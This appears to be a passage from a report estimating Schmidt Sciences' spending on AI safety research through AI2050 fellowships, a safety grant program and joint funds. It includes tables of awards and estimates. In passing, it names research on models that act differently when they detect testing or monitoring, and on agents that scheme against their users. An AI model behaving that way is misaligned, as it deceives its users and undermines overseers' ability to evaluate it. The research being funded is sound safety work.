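Five of these 11 fellows work on safety, if safety research means projects that mainly aim to find, measure or prevent harmful or unreliable behavior by AI systems. They are Bach, Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Bajcsy and Fried. Fried's project is the least clear case because better communication would also make agents more useful.

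The 11 are not a representative sample of the 28 fellows, because they are the ones whose universities or professional networks published news about them. Members of ELLIS are also more likely to work on AI systems than on their economic or social effects. The five make up about 18% of all 28 fellows, but that is a minimum, and the real share could be much higher depending on what the other 17 do.

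Earlier fellows also worked on safety. Christian Schroeder de Witt, a 2025 fellow at Oxford, is studying threats from interacting agents. According to Oxford Sparks, he will try to establish how far such threats can be detected in principle and will design safer ways for agents to communicate. His project is close to the multi-agent part of the safety program's agenda, which Schmidt Sciences published the following year.

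### Researchers with awards from both programs

As of June 2026, Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* listed about 60 people under the Science of Trustworthy AI. At least three of them are also AI2050 fellows:

- Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, became a Senior Fellow in 2025.
- Andrea Bajcsy became an Early Career Fellow in 2026.
- Maksym Andriushchenko became an Early Career Fellow in 2026.

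Bajcsy and Andriushchenko were therefore on the safety program's list before Schmidt Sciences announced their fellowships. More people may have both awards, because the directory is incomplete. It leaves out Zico Kolter, who received a grant in the first safety round.

The two awards may pay for different work. One inference-time project is about the safety of robots that reason in steps, which is close to Bajcsy's fellowship project, but Schmidt Sciences does not say who leads the safety project. If Bajcsy leads it, the fellowship may extend research that the safety program started. Song's and Andriushchenko's safety projects are also hard to identify from the published titles.

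In the safety program's 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences cites a 2025 paper by Abdelnabi and Salem in asking how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test. It cites her again on models that adapt to being monitored. The June directory does not list her as a safety grantee, so the public evidence shows that her work influenced the agenda but not that the program has funded her.

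The agenda also cites a paper by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave three times in its section on oversight. The directory lists Cundy as an awardee of the safety program, and Schmidt Sciences named Gleave an AI2050 fellow in 2025.

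## How much has Schmidt funding for AI safety research grown?

Schmidt Sciences awarded between $10 million and $20 million in the safety program's first two rounds, both in 2025. It was already funding some safety research through AI2050. Its new awards for safety research, including an estimated share of the fellowships, totaled about four to six times as much in 2025 as in 2024. Growth since then is unknown because Schmidt Sciences has not published any results from its 2026 safety calls.

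### Announced awards

Most of the sums in the table below come from the Schmidts' own organizations. Schmidt Futures' *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* gives the figure for the 2023 Senior Fellows. The total for the 2025 fellows comes from *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber*, which Manning (2025) wrote for Harvard's Kempner Institute, and the total for 2026 comes from Kohlhaas. Each average is the announced sum divided by the number of awards, so if the sum was announced as "up to" an amount, the average is a maximum.

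| Date | Group or round | Announced sum | Awards | Average award | Length | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 | AI2050, first Senior Fellows | Not stated | 5 | Unknown | Not stated | Unknown | Schmidt Futures |
| Nov 2022 | AI2050, 2022 Early Career Fellows | Up to $4 million | 15 | $267,000 | 2 years | $133,000 | Schmidt Futures |
| 2023 | AI2050, 2023 Senior Fellows | Up to $7 million | 7 | $1 million | 2 years | $500,000 | Schmidt Futures |
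| Mar 2024 | AI2050, 2023 Early Career Fellows | Up to $5.5 million | 19 | $289,000 | 2 years | $145,000 | Schmidt Sciences |
| Dec 2024 | AI2050, all 2024 fellows | Up to $12 million | 25 | $480,000 | 2 years | $240,000 | Schmidt Sciences |
| Feb 2025 | Safety program, first round | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | Not stated | Unknown | Schmidt Sciences |
| 2025 | Safety program, inference-time compute | Not stated | 19 | At most $500,000 | 12–18 months | Unknown | Schmidt Sciences |
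| Nov 2025 | AI2050, all 2025 fellows | More than $18 million | 28 | $643,000 | 3 years | $214,000 | Manning |
| Oct 2026 | AI2050, all 2026 fellows | Up to $16 million | 28 | $571,000 | 3 years | $190,000 | Kohlhaas |

AI2050's total funding rose from $12 million for the 2024 fellows to $18 million for the 2025 fellows, mainly because the awards became a year longer. Each group from 2023 to 2025 received about $6 million per year of its awards, while the 2026 group receives at most $5.3 million per year. On these figures, the average 2026 fellow receives about $50,000 a year less than the average 2024 fellow.

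The longer awards should still raise AI2050's yearly spending. When awards lasted two years, AI2050 was funding two groups of fellows at any time, for a total of about $12 million a year. It will fund three groups at a time with three-year awards, which would cost about $17 million a year if later groups are of similar size.

The 2023 Senior Fellows could receive an average of $1 million each, more than three times the average for that year's Early Career Fellows. Later totals combine both types of fellow, so the 2026 average of $571,000 is a poor guide to what any one fellow receives.

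In the safety program's first round, the average project received about $370,000. That is more than an Early Career Fellow could get in 2023 but much less than the average Senior Fellow received. Schmidt Sciences did not say in the launch announcement how long the projects would last, so it is hard to compare the two programs' first awards on an annual basis.

No total is available for the inference-time compute round, but one university published the size of its award. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) describes a $300,000 grant to Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington. She is studying motivated reasoning in language models, which in people means reasoning toward a conclusion they already favor. The project closely resembles one on Schmidt Sciences' inference-time list, so it probably belongs to that round. The round's 19 projects would have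 cost $5.7 million at $300,000 each, or $9.5 million at the maximum of $500,000 each.

### From announcements to spending

Actual spending may be lower than an "up to" figure. In 2022, for instance, 15 early-career awards at the $300,000 limit would have cost $4.5 million, more than the $4 million Schmidt Futures had set aside.

The announced sums for AI2050 add up to $62.5 million, half of the Schmidts' five-year, $125 million pledge. This total combines maximum amounts with one minimum, the "more than $18 million" for 2025. It excludes funding for the first five Senior Fellows and any extra money for collaboration or computing, so some of the other half of the pledge may have been spent.

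A three-year award announced in 2026 pays for work until about 2029, so counting all of it as 2026 spending would exaggerate that year's total. Schmidt Sciences may also not make the later payments, because the safety program funds large projects one year at a time, as the multi-agent call does, according to *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If Schmidt Sciences announced a $3 million project and stopped it after the first of three equal payments, it would have spent $1 million.

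Schmidt Sciences also did not give a cash value for the computing and model access it offered the first safety grantees. A $370,000 grant with free computing can pay for more research than the same grant without it.

Schmidt Sciences may also have made safety grants outside these rounds. It describes its 2025 impact report as "not a comprehensive accounting" of what it supports. In July 2025, it said it had supported the safety research of AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Bengio was a researcher on one of the first 27 projects, so the statement could refer to that grant or to another one.

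### Joint funds

Schmidt Sciences also supports safety research through three funds with other donors. None of the funds' announcements gives its share.

The oldest is the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023 and has more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies that founded the forum, and from philanthropic donors. These donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. The forum took over management of the fund from the Meridian Institute after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

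The forum chose 11 grantees from over 100 proposals. Together they had received more than $5 million when the forum named them, an average of at least $455,000 each. Some of the projects resemble those in the safety program, such as Apollo Research's work on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users. Others are about biological and cyber threats. FAR.AI, which AI2050 fellow Adam Gleave runs, also received a grant, so Schmidt money may have supported its work through both the fellowship and the grant.

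The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is potentially larger. When Schmidt Sciences joined in July 2025, the coalition planned to provide up to $20 million in total and up to $1.3 million per project. The other members included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several British and philanthropic funders. Members could contribute grants, computing or venture capital, and Schmidt Sciences did not say which it would provide.

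The newest funding is the multi-agent fund, which Schmidt Sciences manages. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes two sizes of grant, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million, both for one to two years. No published terms suggest that the five funders will split the $10 million equally, at $2 million each. The Cooperative AI Foundation applies the 10% limit on indirect costs to "any projects funded by Schmidt Sciences," which suggests that each funder will pay for particular projects. If so, Schmidt Sciences' share may depend on which proposals win.

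### The 2026 calls

As of mid-November 2026, the news on Schmidt Sciences' home page included the new AI2050 fellows and an award for AI research in the humanities, but no winners of the safety program's main call. Decisions on that call had been due months earlier. Schmidt Sciences may have told applicants privately, or the decisions may be late.

The results could change the program's size considerably. Two Tier 2 projects at $5 million each, or 10 Tier 1 projects at the $1 million limit, would match the first round's total of $10 million. A $5 million project lasting three years would receive about $1.7 million a year, nearly nine times the average for a 2026 AI2050 fellow.

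However, Schmidt Sciences gave no overall budget in the call, and the limits on individual grants do not show how many it will make. Commercial grant directories do not provide a reliable answer either. Granted AI's *AI Safety Fundamental Research* lists a range of $500,000 to $10 million, which does not match Schmidt Sciences' own tiers, and carries a warning that the entry may be outdated.

The interpretability pilot has no published total or results either. The Cooperative AI Foundation planned to notify applicants to the multi-agent call in the autumn, but no list of winners is public.

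### A lower and an upper estimate

The estimates below cover awards announced from 2022 to 2026. They leave out the joint funds, because Schmidt Sciences' share is unknown, and the 2026 safety calls, because no awards are public.

The lower estimate for the safety program includes only the published amounts, which are $10 million for the first round and $300,000 for Caliskan. The upper estimate assumes all 19 inference-time projects received the maximum. Both estimates use exactly $10 million for the first round, though Schmidt Sciences later put it at "more than $10 million."

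Estimating the funding for AI2050's safety projects requires a bigger assumption, because Schmidt Sciences does not publish the amount each fellow receives. At least five of the 28 fellows named in 2026, or 18%, work on safety. Those five are 45% of the 11 fellows whose projects are described above. The estimates apply these two shares to the $62.5 million announced for all the groups.

| | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
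|---|---|---|
| Safety program, first round | $10 million | $10 million |
| Safety program, inference-time compute | $0.3 million | $9.5 million |
| **Safety program total** | **$10.3 million** | **$19.5 million** |
| AI2050 safety projects | $11.2 million | $28.4 million |
| **Total with AI2050** | **$21.5 million** | **$47.9 million** |

The AI2050 figures are rough. Safety may have made up a larger or smaller share of earlier groups, and a safety project led by a Senior Fellow probably costs more than one led by an Early Career Fellow. Roger Grosse, for example, was one of five Senior Fellows in 2024. According to Schmidt Sciences, he is looking for ways to limit the probability of rare, harmful behavior that may not appear when developers test a model. If his award was much larger than average, counting him as one fellow out of 25 understates safety funding that year.

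Adding the three joint funds in full would raise the upper estimate to about $88 million, but this would be misleading because it would credit the Schmidts with money from AI companies, governments and other philanthropists. It would also include a multi-agent fund that has not announced any grants.

Under the same assumptions, about $2 million to $5 million of AI2050's awards to the 2024 group went to safety projects. In 2025, the fellowship and the safety program together awarded about $14 million to $28 million for safety, roughly five to six times as much. The increase is closer to fourfold if the 2023 Early Career Fellows are counted in 2024, the year Schmidt Sciences named them.

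Most of this increase came from the new program. On these assumptions, AI2050's safety funding would have grown by half, mostly because of the extra year of funding. The calculation leaves out the AI Safety Fund, so the real increase was smaller if Schmidt Sciences contributed heavily to that fund in 2024.

Only AI2050's awards can be counted for 2026, and they include about $3 million to $7 million for safety. This doesn't show that Schmidt funding fell after 2025, because a few large grants from the main safety call would bring the 2026 total above 2025's.

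### Compared with other grants

In July 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, made a single grant much larger than the safety program's known awards. It awarded up to $160 million to Resolution, an alignment research organization previously named Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base amount and the other $52 million depends on the organization's hiring and its need for computing.

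The base amount of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is five to 10 times the estimated total for the safety program's first two rounds, and more than twice the upper estimate that includes AI2050. The grants have different purposes, since Coefficient Giving is paying to build up one organization while Schmidt Sciences has divided its money among dozens of academic and nonprofit projects. Resolution will also pass on a small part of its grant to other researchers.

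The safety program's first round was also modest by Schmidt Sciences' own standards. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences announced $26 million for researchers who turn climate models into practical action and up to $20 million for eight scientists in its Polymaths program. Its October award for AI and the humanities was $10 million, the same amount it announced for the first 27 safety projects.
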